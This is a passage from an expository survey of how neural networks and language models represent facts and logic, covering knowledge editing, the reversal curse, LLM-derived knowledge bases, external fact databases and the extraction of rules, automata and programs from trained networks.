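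A bag of heuristics may fail on any sum that its units don't cover, unlike the definition of addition that Walid Saba wanted a machine to have, which covers all numbers.

Evidence that networks do arithmetic by heuristics doesn't necessarily conflict with the tensor product results. McCoy and colleagues studied how a network represents a problem, while the heuristics concern how it uses that representation. A network could track the order of the numbers perfectly and still combine them by rules of thumb. The two findings may be related, though, because arithmetic had the largest accuracy gap of the six tasks and was the only one where the equation failed on unfamiliar pairings.

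The vectors a network learns can also have structure. Lee and colleagues describe a small network that Bai and others trained in 2025 to multiply. It arranged its vectors for the ten digits like the corners of a pentagonal prism. One pentagon holds the even digits and the other the odd ones, and a digit's position around its pentagon gives its remainder after division by five. The arrangement therefore contains some of the arithmetic, whereas a logical store would normally use ten arbitrary symbols and put everything about them into rules.

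### Do networks merely implement symbols?

If networks have learned symbolic structure, both sides of the old debate can cite it as support. Eliminativists think the success of neural networks lets scientists drop symbols from their theories of the mind. Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, think a network can behave symbolically only by implementing a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues prefer limitivism, which Smolensky proposed and named in 1988. On this view, networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them.

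They give two main reasons. First, their edits usually worked, whereas a true symbol system would respond correctly every time. Second, the separate network reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from GPT-OSS's middle-layer vectors at the full stops, but 96% from the equation's imitations of those vectors, even though it had trained only on the originals. They conclude that GPT-OSS has a noisy version of a structure that the equation expresses cleanly.

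Neither reason is decisive. An edit can fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles. The equation also receives the actual words of the sentence, so it can't lose them, while the full stop's vector probably has to hold other information that helps GPT-OSS predict what comes next. The apparent noise in the vector may be information that the equation leaves out. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest that departures from exact symbols could help networks handle the less clear-cut aspects of language.

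GPT-OSS learned something that works very much like roles for subject and object, although nobody built those roles into it. This is good evidence that a system doesn't need a separate logical store just to represent who did what to whom. The structure may ultimately come from people, since the training text is full of human-written grammar, mathematics and code, but the network still acquired it by learning.

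However, a model can represent structure and still reason incorrectly with it. GPT-OSS represented the premises of the logic problems well enough for the equation to replace them, but it still chose the wrong conclusion about a quarter of the time. These errors are a reason to give the model a solver as a tool, but not a permanent store of explicit logic.

The learned structure also isn't readable in the way McCarthy wanted. It meets the causal half of Smith's hypothesis, because editing it changes what the model does. But people can read it only through an equation or a probe fitted to a known set of roles or predicates. The GPT-OSS experiments alone took more than 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Probes of this kind would show the bank's inspector only what she had already thought to look for.

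## Whether facts stored in weights behave like propositions

Probes and tensor products describe what a network computes while it reads a text, but most of what a language model knows is already in its weights. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that facts stored in certain networks are nothing like a list of propositions.

Network A was a small network trained to classify sixteen statements as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have fleas" (false). Each statement was encoded as sixteen ones and zeros, half for the animal and half for the feature. Sixteen input units fed four hidden units, which fed one output unit. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified two statements that were not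 in its training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

Ramsey and colleagues trained Network A on sixteen statements, including "Dogs have fur", but no part of the network holds that fact. Each answer depends on many weights and hidden units, and each weight affects the answers to many statements. The researchers also trained Network B on the same sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs". Adding that fact to a store of logical statements would take one line, but the two networks differed in many places, and no group of weights in B corresponded to the extra fact.

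The comparison is a little unfair to networks. Two networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even when they learn the same list, so the comparison doesn't show that adding one fact to a trained network has to disturb everything else.

### What follows for belief

Ramsey and colleagues thought that such networks threatened the ordinary idea of belief. They use the term propositional modularity for three things people assume about beliefs. Beliefs are separate from one another, each has a meaning, and each can play its own part in causing thoughts and actions. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train, but Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for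 the season and that the train no longer runs. If Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, it makes sense to ask which of the two beliefs he used. The question makes no sense for Network A, which uses the same weights for every answer.

They concluded that if human memory works like Network A, beliefs don't exist, just like phlogiston, the substance earlier chemists thought burning things gave off. They took no position on whether human memory does work that way, and thought Fodor and Pylyshyn might be glad to use the argument against neural networks.

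Some critics suggested that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activations that the statement "Dogs have fur" produces in the network's hidden units. But that pattern lasts only while the network processes the statement, and a standing belief has to last longer. Other critics identified the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is idle.

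Another group of philosophers denied that ordinary talk of belief depends on how the brain stores anything. Bogdan sees such talk as a social practice of sharing information about one another, which doesn't assume a particular architecture of the mind. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* draws a comparison with quantum physics, which doesn't support our everyday picture of solid objects but doesn't imply that there are no tables. For AI, Chalmers avoids part of the dispute by asking about a system's models and goals, which people don't usually think require a mind.

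The most important objection for AI was that a network might store each fact separately in a way nobody had noticed. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the addresses could erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, though they saw no reason to expect one.

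### Changing one fact

In 2022 Kevin Meng and others looked for something like those addresses in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". In the first run, the model answers "Paris". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for the tower's name, and the model no longer gives that answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one of the activations from the first run. If "Paris" comes back, that activation carried the information. Many of the activations that restored the answer were in the middle layers, at the last piece of the tower's name.

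Meng and others then treated a block of weights at that point as a table of associations. Multiplying the weights by a vector for the subject, the key, gives a vector for what the model associates with it, the value. To move the tower to Rome, their editing method, ROME, works out a value that would make the model answer "Rome", and changes the weights so that the tower's key produces it. In its simplest form, the change is

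W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

where W is the old block of weights, k is the key and v is the new value. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, and any key at right angles to k still gives its old value. But suppose the tower's key is [1, 0] and the Louvre's is [0.8, 0.6]. The Louvre's value then shifts by 0.8 times as much as the tower's, so the edit also moves the Louvre most of the way to Rome. ROME adjusts the formula to disturb typical keys as little as possible, but it can't protect every key that overlaps with the tower's.

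The edits often worked even when the question used different words, so facts in a language model are easier to change one at a time than we would expect from Network A. But this isn't quite the hidden code that the critics had in mind. In 2023, Peter Hase and others found that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model had stored the fact.

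A change to one fact should change whatever depends on it. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is in Italy, and a visitor from Berlin has to travel south to see it. Roi Cohen and others tested these ripple effects in 2023 with about 5,000 edits. For each edit, they asked questions whose answers should change and others whose answers should stay the same. The editing methods of the time often taught the model the new fact without updating the facts that depend on it. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked better.

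In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025) set a stricter standard, which they call belief depth. An implanted fact has to affect the model's answers to related questions, including rough estimates several logical steps away. It has to hold up when the model examines it or a user challenges it. The model also has to represent it, as measured by probes, in much the same way as facts it really learned. Simple prompting and direct edits to the weights both failed to meet this standard. Training the model further on documents that a language model had written to be consistent with the new fact often succeeded. Even then, facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle, and their representations differed from those of genuine knowledge.

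So a model can learn a new fact along with many of its consequences, but the method that does this best involves far more than changing one line. Critics of Network A objected that Henry needs to hear only once where the keys are, whereas a network needs retraining. The best method trains the model on many documents, which is still retraining. Belief depth also measures how far a new fact spreads to what depends on it, not whether everything else stays the same.

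### From "A is B" to "B is A"

A logical store that contains SpouseOf(Maria, Greg) and a rule that marriage is symmetric can derive SpouseOf(Greg, Maria). In 2023 Lukas Berglund and others tested whether language models can also reverse facts they learn in training. They trained models on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The models could then identify what Barrington had directed, but when asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*, they were no more likely to give her name than a random one. Berglund and others called this the reversal curse.

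"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, yet might not name him when asked who her son is.

The models can easily reverse the sentence about Barrington when it is in the prompt, so the problem is in what training stores, not in the inference itself. The training objective offers a simple explanation. A model trained on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" learns to predict the second name after the first, but nothing in that step makes the first name more likely after the second. Training on both orders helps, but somebody has to supply the reversed sentence.

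In 2025 Boshi Wang and Huan Sun proposed a deeper cause, the binding problem. A model may represent Pfeiffer differently when she starts a sentence than when she is the answer, so what it learns about her in one position doesn't carry over to the other. In controlled experiments, a network they built with a different design learned to reverse facts without seeing them in reverse. Andrew Lampinen and others found a remedy for ordinary models the same year. Models draw inferences well from text in a prompt, so the researchers had a model write out what follows from its training texts and added the results to the training data. This improved reversal and other kinds of generalisation. These additions can go out of date, like the saved conclusions in a logical store.

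### Writing out what a model knows

Measuring how often a widely used model has a fact in only one direction requires a long list of the model's facts, which experiments on invented film directors don't provide. The GPTKB project produces such lists. A program prompts a language model for all the facts it has about one starting entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model answers in triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Europe, hasMajorCity, Munich). The program then prompts the model about each name in the answers, and repeats this with the new names that come back. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) reports that the first run, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, took 27 hours, cost $3,500 and produced 101 million triples.

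For the next version, *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1, a stronger model, to collect 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities for about $14,000. An automatic check against web searches rated 75.5% of a sample as true and 19.5% as false.

In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) then searched this list for inconsistencies. Only 16% of the spouse triples and 23% of the sibling triples had a counterpart in the other direction. The program might just have failed to ask the right question, so they took 100 of the spouse triples without a counterpart and asked GPT-4.1 directly for the missing one. It gave the right spouse 9% of the time, no answer 13%, and a wrong answer 78%.

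They conclude from this that the model can't judge whether a relation is symmetric, but the test supports a narrower claim. GPT-4.1 may be able to identify marriage as symmetric and still be unable to recall whom an obscure person married, and the test included only cases where it had already failed once.

A missing triple is also less serious than a contradiction. A single rule about marriage could fill such gaps in GPTKB, which is an advantage of having the facts in logical form. But the rule would double the false triples as well as the true ones.

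The audit also found more than 4,000 triples about family relations in which a fictional character turned into a real person or the reverse. For example, the character Alexander Hamilton in the play *Hamilton* is married to Eliza, but when the program asked about Eliza, the model described the historical woman. A logical store would give the character and the historical woman separate identifiers, but a language model learns from strings of text, and the same string can name both.

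*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes GPTKB 2.0, the latest version, which adds identifiers. GPT-5.1 produced the facts. Whenever a name comes up, a smaller model checks whether it refers to any similar entry, using the entries' descriptions and the triple that contains the name. For example, if "Munich" appears among an actor's notable works, it must be the film. The run took 70 days, cost about $7,000 and produced 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. The knowledge base has separate entries for 309 faculties of law and links 128 different names to the United States.

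When the program matched a new name to an entry with a different label, it still chose the wrong entry in 9 of 100 cases. GPTKB 2.0 gives the eurozone 30 members instead of the actual 21, partly because it has trouble separating countries from their governments. Matching by name alone would have given it 365.

In *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), human checkers rated 94.5% of 200 triples as true, a large apparent improvement on the previous version. An automatic judge rated 92.8% as true when it saw a description of each subject, but only 80% when it saw the triples alone. Much of the improvement may therefore come from telling the checker which subject a triple is about, such as which Munich, and a smaller part from better knowledge in GPT-5.1.

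Models seem to become more consistent as they grow. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models more often gave consistent answers when researchers asked about the same belief in several ways. A separate store can also repair a model's answers. *BeliefBank* (2021) saved each answer with a confidence weight and used a solver to look for the revision that gave up the least weight. Suppose a model's answers include that a swallow is a bird, with a weight of 0.9, and that a swallow is a fish, with a weight of 0.6. Nothing can be both, so the solver rejects the second answer, which has the lower weight. This made the whole system more consistent and more accurate. But it can't help when the model is confidently wrong, because the solver would then keep the error and reject the correct answer.

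GPTKB shows that people can get millions of mostly true propositions out of a model. It doesn't show that the weights contain them as separate items, because it records only the model's answers, and *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) warns that these depend on how the prompt is worded. Correcting a triple in GPTKB doesn't change the model's answer.

### Moving the facts out of the weights

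A more radical approach is to keep many facts out of the weights from the start. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built models that do this, now called limited memory language models (LMLMs). They had a language model mark specific facts in Wikipedia text, such as the date and place of Napoleon's birth. They stored these facts in a database of 54.6 million entries, each with an entity, a relation and a value, and inserted a lookup request before each fact in the training text.

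To fill in Napoleon's birthplace, the trained model writes a request for it. A program finds the closest match in a database and inserts "Ajaccio" into the text, and the model continues from there. The model learned to write these requests during training, but the measure of error ignored the values that came back, so training did little to make the model memorise them. General knowledge, such as that people have mothers and birthplaces, stays in the weights.

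For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained ordinary models of the same sizes on the same articles, without lookups. FActScore measures how many of the claims in a model's short biographies are correct, and T-REx tests whether the model can fill in a missing fact.

| Model | FActScore | T-REx (answer among the first five words) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382 million weights | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| LMLM of the same size | 31.9% | 58.1% |
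| The same LMLM without its database | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 34.0% | 60.5% |

With its database, the small model performed almost as well as one about eighteen times its size. It did as well as the ordinary model on general tests of language understanding.

The design helped most with deletion. In the TOFU test, a model learns about 200 fictional authors and then has to forget some of them without losing anything else. Zhao and colleagues deleted the entries for 5% of the authors. A statistical test couldn't distinguish the result from a model that had never learned about them, and performance elsewhere didn't fall. NPO, a leading method that removes facts by changing the weights, made the model worse at other things. Zhao and colleagues expect corrections to be equally simple, since these would only require changing an entry, but they measured only deletion.

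To get these gains, a large model had to annotate examples, and a smaller one then had to annotate the whole of the training text. Every lookup adds words that the model must generate, and an inexact match can return the wrong fact. The largest LMLM had only 382 million weights, tiny by current standards, so these results don't show whether the advantage would survive in a leading model. The weights also still hold some facts that were meant to be only in the database. Without its database, the LMLM still got 38.5% on T-REx. Some of that is probably guesswork, but a company asked to delete someone's data couldn't be sure that removing it from the database was enough.

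Logical form wasn't always better for the outside facts, either. Zhao and colleagues also gave an ordinary model with 355 million weights the four most relevant Wikipedia articles as plain text. It scored lower than the LMLM of the same size on biographies (20.1% against 23.9%) but much higher on T-REx (75.8% against 58.7%).

The database also has no rules for inferring one entry from another. If Greg moves to Canada and someone updates his country, a separate entry for his continent will still be "Europe". A request for Maria's husband fails if the database lists her only as Greg's wife. Moving facts out of the weights makes them easy to delete, but to work out what else a change affects, the system would need either a program that applies rules to the entries or what the network has learned about geography and marriage.

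## How trained networks are converted into rules, automata and programs

GPTKB records a model's answers one fact at a time. In extraction, researchers instead try to convert a whole trained network into a set of rules, an automaton or a program that gives the same outputs. The easiest thing to convert is a single neuron with true-or-false inputs. Suppose a neuron has three inputs with weights 2, 2 and 1, and fires when the weighted sum is at least 3. With 1 for true and 0 for false, any two true inputs give a sum of at least 3, and one alone gives at most 2. The rule "at least two of the three inputs are true" therefore gives the same output as the neuron for all eight combinations of inputs.

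A neuron with weights 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 and a threshold of 1.9 computes the same rule, since its two smallest weights add up to 2.0 and its largest is only 1.2. But the two neurons can behave differently inside a network, where inputs usually lie somewhere between true and false. With inputs of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the first neuron's weighted sum is 3.6, so it fires, while the second's is 1.89, so it doesn't. The rule doesn't capture this difference because it covers only inputs that are exactly true or false.

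Eight combinations of inputs are easy to check, but the number doubles with each extra input, as it does for a logical store. In a real network, most neurons also take their inputs from other neurons. Researchers have therefore needed shortcuts, each of which works for a particular kind of network.

### Rules and decision trees

Jude Shavlik and his students at the University of Wisconsin developed two of the best-known early methods. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) began with rules that experts had written, set a network's weights to compute those rules, and trained it on examples. They then converted the improved network back into rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold".

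Their method sorts each neuron's incoming weights into groups of similar size and replaces every weight in a group with the group's average. It then drops groups too weak to affect whether the neuron fires, readjusts the thresholds and writes out the rule. For the second neuron above, the average weight is about 1.07. Two true inputs give 2.13, which exceeds the threshold of 1.9, but one gives only 1.07, so the rule is "at least two of three".

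*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* had already tested the idea on problems from molecular biology, using networks that read stretches of DNA about sixty letters long. The extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the networks, and better than the rules from programs that edited the experts' rules directly. So even someone who wants knowledge in logical form may do well to pass it through a network first.

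d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, describe this loop of inserting rules, training and extracting them again as the neurosymbolic cycle. They warn that nothing guarantees the inserted rules will survive training. The method also benefits from the way these networks begin, because weights that start out equal are more likely to stay in tidy groups than weights that start out random.

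Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, got around this by ignoring the weights. Their program, TREPAN, builds a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. Programs that learn trees from a fixed set of data soon run short of examples. If each question splits the examples in half, a set of one thousand is down to about one per branch after ten questions. TREPAN can generate as many new inputs as it needs and run the network to get the answers. Craven's doctoral thesis (1996) describes this as turning extraction into a learning task, with the network supplying the answers.

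Because TREPAN uses only a network's outputs, it can in principle convert a network of any size or design. Craven and Shavlik reported that it scaled well to large networks, although a large network in 1995 had perhaps a few hundred inputs. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* describes a harder test, on a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The extracted tree predicted the rate as accurately as the network did.

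### Accuracy and fidelity

An extracted form can be measured by its accuracy, which is how often it is right, and its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same output as the network. Suppose a network makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right, and a set of rules agrees with it on 950. In each of the other 50 cases, either the network or the rules must be right, but not both. The rules are therefore right on 850 decisions if the network was right in all 50 cases, and on 950 if it was wrong in all of them. With a fidelity of 95%, their accuracy could be anywhere between 85% and 95%.

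Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence of fidelity, since two systems with the same score can fail on different cases, as GPT-OSS and its fitted equation could. If a network and a tree each predict the direction of the market correctly 60% of the time, they might agree on as few as 20% of days. The exchange-rate tree's predictive accuracy alone doesn't show how often it agreed with its network, but the two probably agreed much more often than that, because TREPAN builds its trees from the network's own answers.

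A currency trader would accept a decision tree that corrects some of the network's mistakes. The bank's inspector needs the tree to reproduce those mistakes, so she should ask for fidelity, which is how closely the tree's outputs match the network's.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Decision trees suit inputs with a fixed number of features. For text and other sequences, researchers long used recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a state vector after each one. The natural thing to extract from such a network is an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. For example, an automaton needs only four states to accept strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row. Three states record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth records that three 0s in a row have appeared.

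The difficulty is deciding which of the network's vectors count as the same state. A method from 1996 divided the range of each number in the vector into equal intervals. Even with two intervals per number, a vector of 50 numbers has 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of intervals, about a million billion. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried this method on their own networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. It often produced automata with more than 60,000 states and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

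Weiss and colleagues used an older algorithm, L*, which learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a given string belongs to the language, which the program answers by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, which string it gets wrong. Nobody can answer this directly, so Weiss and colleagues built a second, rough automaton by dividing the network's vectors into a few regions. When the two automata disagree about a string, the program runs the network on it to find out which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* uses the string as a counterexample to revise it. If the rough automaton is wrong, the program splits one of its regions in two.

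Every counterexample is genuine, because the program has checked it against the network. But finding no counterexample doesn't prove that an automaton matches the network, since two automata can agree with each other and both differ from the network.

The method recovered the right automaton in less than two seconds for each of seven small languages that researchers use as a standard test. Weiss and colleagues then trained networks on random ten-state automata with three letters. Their largest networks had two layers and a hidden size of 500. The extracted automata agreed with the networks at least 99.8% of the time on average, even on strings of 1,000 symbols. In a wider set of 54 experiments, 36 produced an automaton for exactly the language on which the network had trained. In one experiment, the program stopped too early and returned a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

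The method was also useful when it failed to produce a good automaton. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which have no @ sign. Random testing found no such errors in 400 seconds. The best automaton for this network had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for a small automaton to represent.

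Another network, trained to recognise balanced brackets, classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Each counterexample added one more level of nesting to the proposed automaton, until one of the last was an unbalanced string that the network had wrongly accepted. Weiss and colleagues say such errors were "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect test scores. Finding them may be more useful than the automaton to anyone relying on a network.

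### Compiling a network into a circuit

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) made the conversion exact for networks whose inputs and neuron outputs are all 0 or 1. Each neuron in such a network is a logical rule, like the one at the start of this section. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron fires when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. When C is false, the neuron fires if A or B is true, and when C is true, it fires only if both A and B are true.

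Connecting these rules in the same way as the neurons gives a logical circuit for the whole network. Most questions about such a circuit are still intractable, so Shi and colleagues compile it into a restricted form that makes them easy to answer. For example, "at least two of A, B and C" can be written as "C and at least one of A and B" or "not C, but both A and B". The two halves can't both be true, so a program can count the cases for each and add them. The first covers three combinations and the second covers one, for a total of four out of eight. If the whole circuit has this structure, a program can count how many of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images satisfy it without listing them.

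Shi and colleagues used black-and-white pictures of handwritten digits, 16 pixels by 16, which is why they had that many images. Their networks had two small filter layers and a single output neuron, and each distinguished between two digits. The network for 0 and 1 was right 98.74% of the time, and its circuit had 5,900 nodes. From the circuit, they could work out the smallest set of pixels that determines the network's output for a given picture. For one picture of a 0, keeping three pixels white was enough for the network to classify it as a 0, whatever the other 253 pixels were. When they filled in those other pixels to look like a 1, the network still classified the picture as a 0.

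They also trained two networks of the same design to distinguish the digit 1 from the digit 2, starting from different random weights. For each possible image, they asked how many pixels they would have to flip to change each network's answer.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Size of the circuit | 3,653 | 440 |
| Average flips needed, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
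| Average flips needed, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Most flips that any image needs | 27 | 13 |

The two networks are almost equally accurate, but the first is much harder to fool. The averages of 11.77 and 3.62 exaggerate the practical difference, because nearly all of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images look like television static. The gap is smaller on real digits, though still considerable. The less robust network had by far the smaller circuit, which is evidence against the idea that a simpler circuit means a better network.

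Compiling even one neuron exactly is NP-hard, so the work probably grows extremely fast in the worst case. It becomes manageable if the weights are whole numbers of modest size, which rounding can produce. Shi and colleagues tested this on single neurons with 256 inputs. With weights rounded to two digits, the neurons that distinguished 0 from 1 were still correct 98.6% of the time, but with five digits, all ten compilation attempts ran out of memory.

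*Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) continues this work by building smaller decision diagrams for individual neurons, which makes the final circuit more compact. The method is meant for verifying that a network is robust rather than for producing something people can read.

### From a network to a Python program

A program with a loop can handle a list of any length, unlike a circuit for a network with 256 inputs, which handles exactly that many. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) introduced MIPS, which automatically turns small recurrent networks into Python programs. For each task, it first searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right. It then simplifies the weights, looks for discrete values encoded in the network's state vectors, and finds the shortest formulas that connect them.

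One task was to add two binary numbers. The network's state vectors formed four tight clusters, which is the right number for two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of assigning the clusters to the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and kept the one that gave the shortest program. With clearer names, the main part of that program is:

```
digit     = carry XOR x XOR y
new carry = (carry + x + y) > 1
```

This is the column addition that children learn, done in binary. The second line is the rule "at least two of three" again. To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), the program starts from the right. The first column has two 1s, so its digit is 0 and it carries 1. The second column also has two 1s, counting the carry, so its digit is 0 and it carries 1 again. The third column has only the carry, so its digit is 1 and the result is 100, which is 4. Nobody had given the network this method or shown it any code.

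Other tasks need whole numbers instead of bits. Suppose a network's state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between these values are all multiples of 1.5, so each value can be written as 1.5 times a whole number (1, 2, 4 or 5) plus 0.2. MIPS therefore decodes each value as its whole number.

If there were no constraint on how a network represents logic, every network would represent every possible body of knowledge, as d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out. MIPS has a lot of freedom in how it interprets a network, but it avoids this problem because its labels have to produce a program that gets every answer right.

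Simplifying a network's weights before translating them can make the resulting program easier to understand. When MIPS converted a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, it first produced a program full of constants such as 198, −11 and 483. After simplifying the weights, it produced one that stores the five latest numbers and adds them. Both programs give the same results, but only the second is easier to understand than the network.

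MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that was given examples of each task and wrote a program directly, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. Michaud and colleagues had left out any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in the other 30 the network had learned the task but the conversion failed. These include tasks that are easy to program by hand, such as finding the largest number so far in a list. In some cases the state vectors were too noisy to sort into whole numbers. In others, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network used continuous quantities, but MIPS treats everything important as discrete. The largest network that any of the tasks required had a state of 81 numbers.

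### Transformers as programs

Today's language models are transformers, which have no single state vector. At each position, a transformer uses an operation called attention to take a weighted average of information from the earlier positions. RASP, a family of small programming languages that began in 2021, has commands that correspond to these steps.

Researchers first learned to convert programs into networks. The 2026 paper *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes how they compile RASP programs into transformers, and lists two collections, one of 121 programs written by GPT-4 and one of 86 programs with their compiled networks. These are useful for testing extraction methods because the correct program is already known. But compiled networks often have more layers than they need, and their weights look quite unlike those of trained networks.

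In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in the ordinary way and then converted them into programs. Theorists had already proved that transformers can be translated into certain logics, but their translations typically produce a separate formula for each number in the network's vectors, and those numbers mean little on their own. Huang and colleagues instead followed each path that information can take through the network and wrote it as a line of code about symbols and positions. The resulting program matches the transformer exactly if a step that rescales the vectors can be replaced by a simpler, linear one.

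The exact copy can be enormous, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. For the task of finding the most common letter in a string, a one-layer transformer became a 56-line program, and a four-layer transformer became a program of 16,201,616 lines. The second stage removes every part that has little effect on the output and, where possible, replaces the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations such as "find the matching symbol". This reduced both programs to three lines, which calculate each letter's share of the string and choose the letter with the largest share.

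Another program checks brackets that may nest up to four deep. Attention computes averages, so it gives the share of symbols that are opening brackets, not their number. The marker at the start of the text occurs exactly once, so the program uses its share as the unit for counting the other symbols. It allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by less than four times the marker's share. Few programmers would have written it that way, but it is correct and fairly easy to follow.

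Huang and colleagues count a conversion as successful if the program gives the same answers as the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. This measure of fidelity is fairly strict, because one different answer anywhere in a string counts as a failure for the whole string, but it still allows the program to differ from the transformer on up to one input in ten.

The transformers were trained on strings of fewer than 50 symbols and also tested on strings of up to 150. On eleven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, all eight transformers that could handle the longer strings were successfully converted, and none of the other three were. On formal languages, nine of the 14 transformers that handled longer strings were converted, and none of the three that didn't.

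Huang and colleagues argue that a failed conversion is evidence that the network relies on many special cases rather than a short program. That fits the pattern of results and the evidence that language models do arithmetic with many narrow rules of thumb. But the conversion also failed for five networks that did handle longer strings. As with a failed probe, the method may have missed a short program that is there, for instance because it couldn't simplify the rescaling step.

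The transformers had at most four layers, four attention heads per layer and vectors of 256 numbers, and each performed a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to amount to a simple program, because its training text is so varied, but they consider it plausible that one contains short programs for particular jobs. There is some evidence for this. Earlier researchers found that language models copy text by finding the last place where the current word occurred and repeating whatever came next, and one of the extracted programs uses the same mechanism.

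### Networks built to be read as formulas

All these methods extract logic from a network that has already been trained. Another approach is to design the network so that its trained weights are already a formula. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, does this with Łukasiewicz's logic of degrees of truth. A neuron that adds two inputs, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with 0 computes "A and B" as that logic defines it, so inputs of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.3. A neuron that adds the inputs and caps the result at 1 computes "A or B". Changing an input's weight from 1 to −1, with a suitable constant, negates that input.

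During training the weights can take any value, so the method has to push them towards −1, 0 or 1. Leandro compares three ways to do this on six small datasets, and none is best on all of them. One dataset, MONK-3, involves classifying imaginary robots by six features. The network became the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)", which is right 97.2% of the time. The formula seems to capture only most of the true rule, although Leandro says it captures the rule. That rule accepts robots whose body isn't octagonal and whose jacket isn't blue, and also those with a green jacket and a sword. If the formula's two terms stand for an octagonal body and a blue jacket, it misses 12 of the 432 possible robots, or 2.8%, which matches its error rate.

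Even integer weights don't always give a readable neuron. A neuron that adds three inputs and subtracts 1 computes "at least two of three" for true-or-false inputs, which is neither an "and" nor an "or". In such cases, Leandro's method breaks the neuron into smaller ones with two inputs each and keeps the closest match. One candidate, "(A or B) and C", is wrong when A and B are true and C is false. The other arrangements also get one of the eight combinations wrong. A larger network could compute the rule exactly with several neurons, but training would have to find that arrangement.

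*Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) avoids such approximations by starting with an unfinished formula. For example, "(A or B, to be chosen) and (C or D, to be chosen) and not E" leaves four possible formulas. Each option gets a weight between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the weights, but the design ensures that exactly one option in each choice is always above 0.5. An expert can fix any part of the formula, such as the conditions that the law requires for a loan, and leave the rest to the data.

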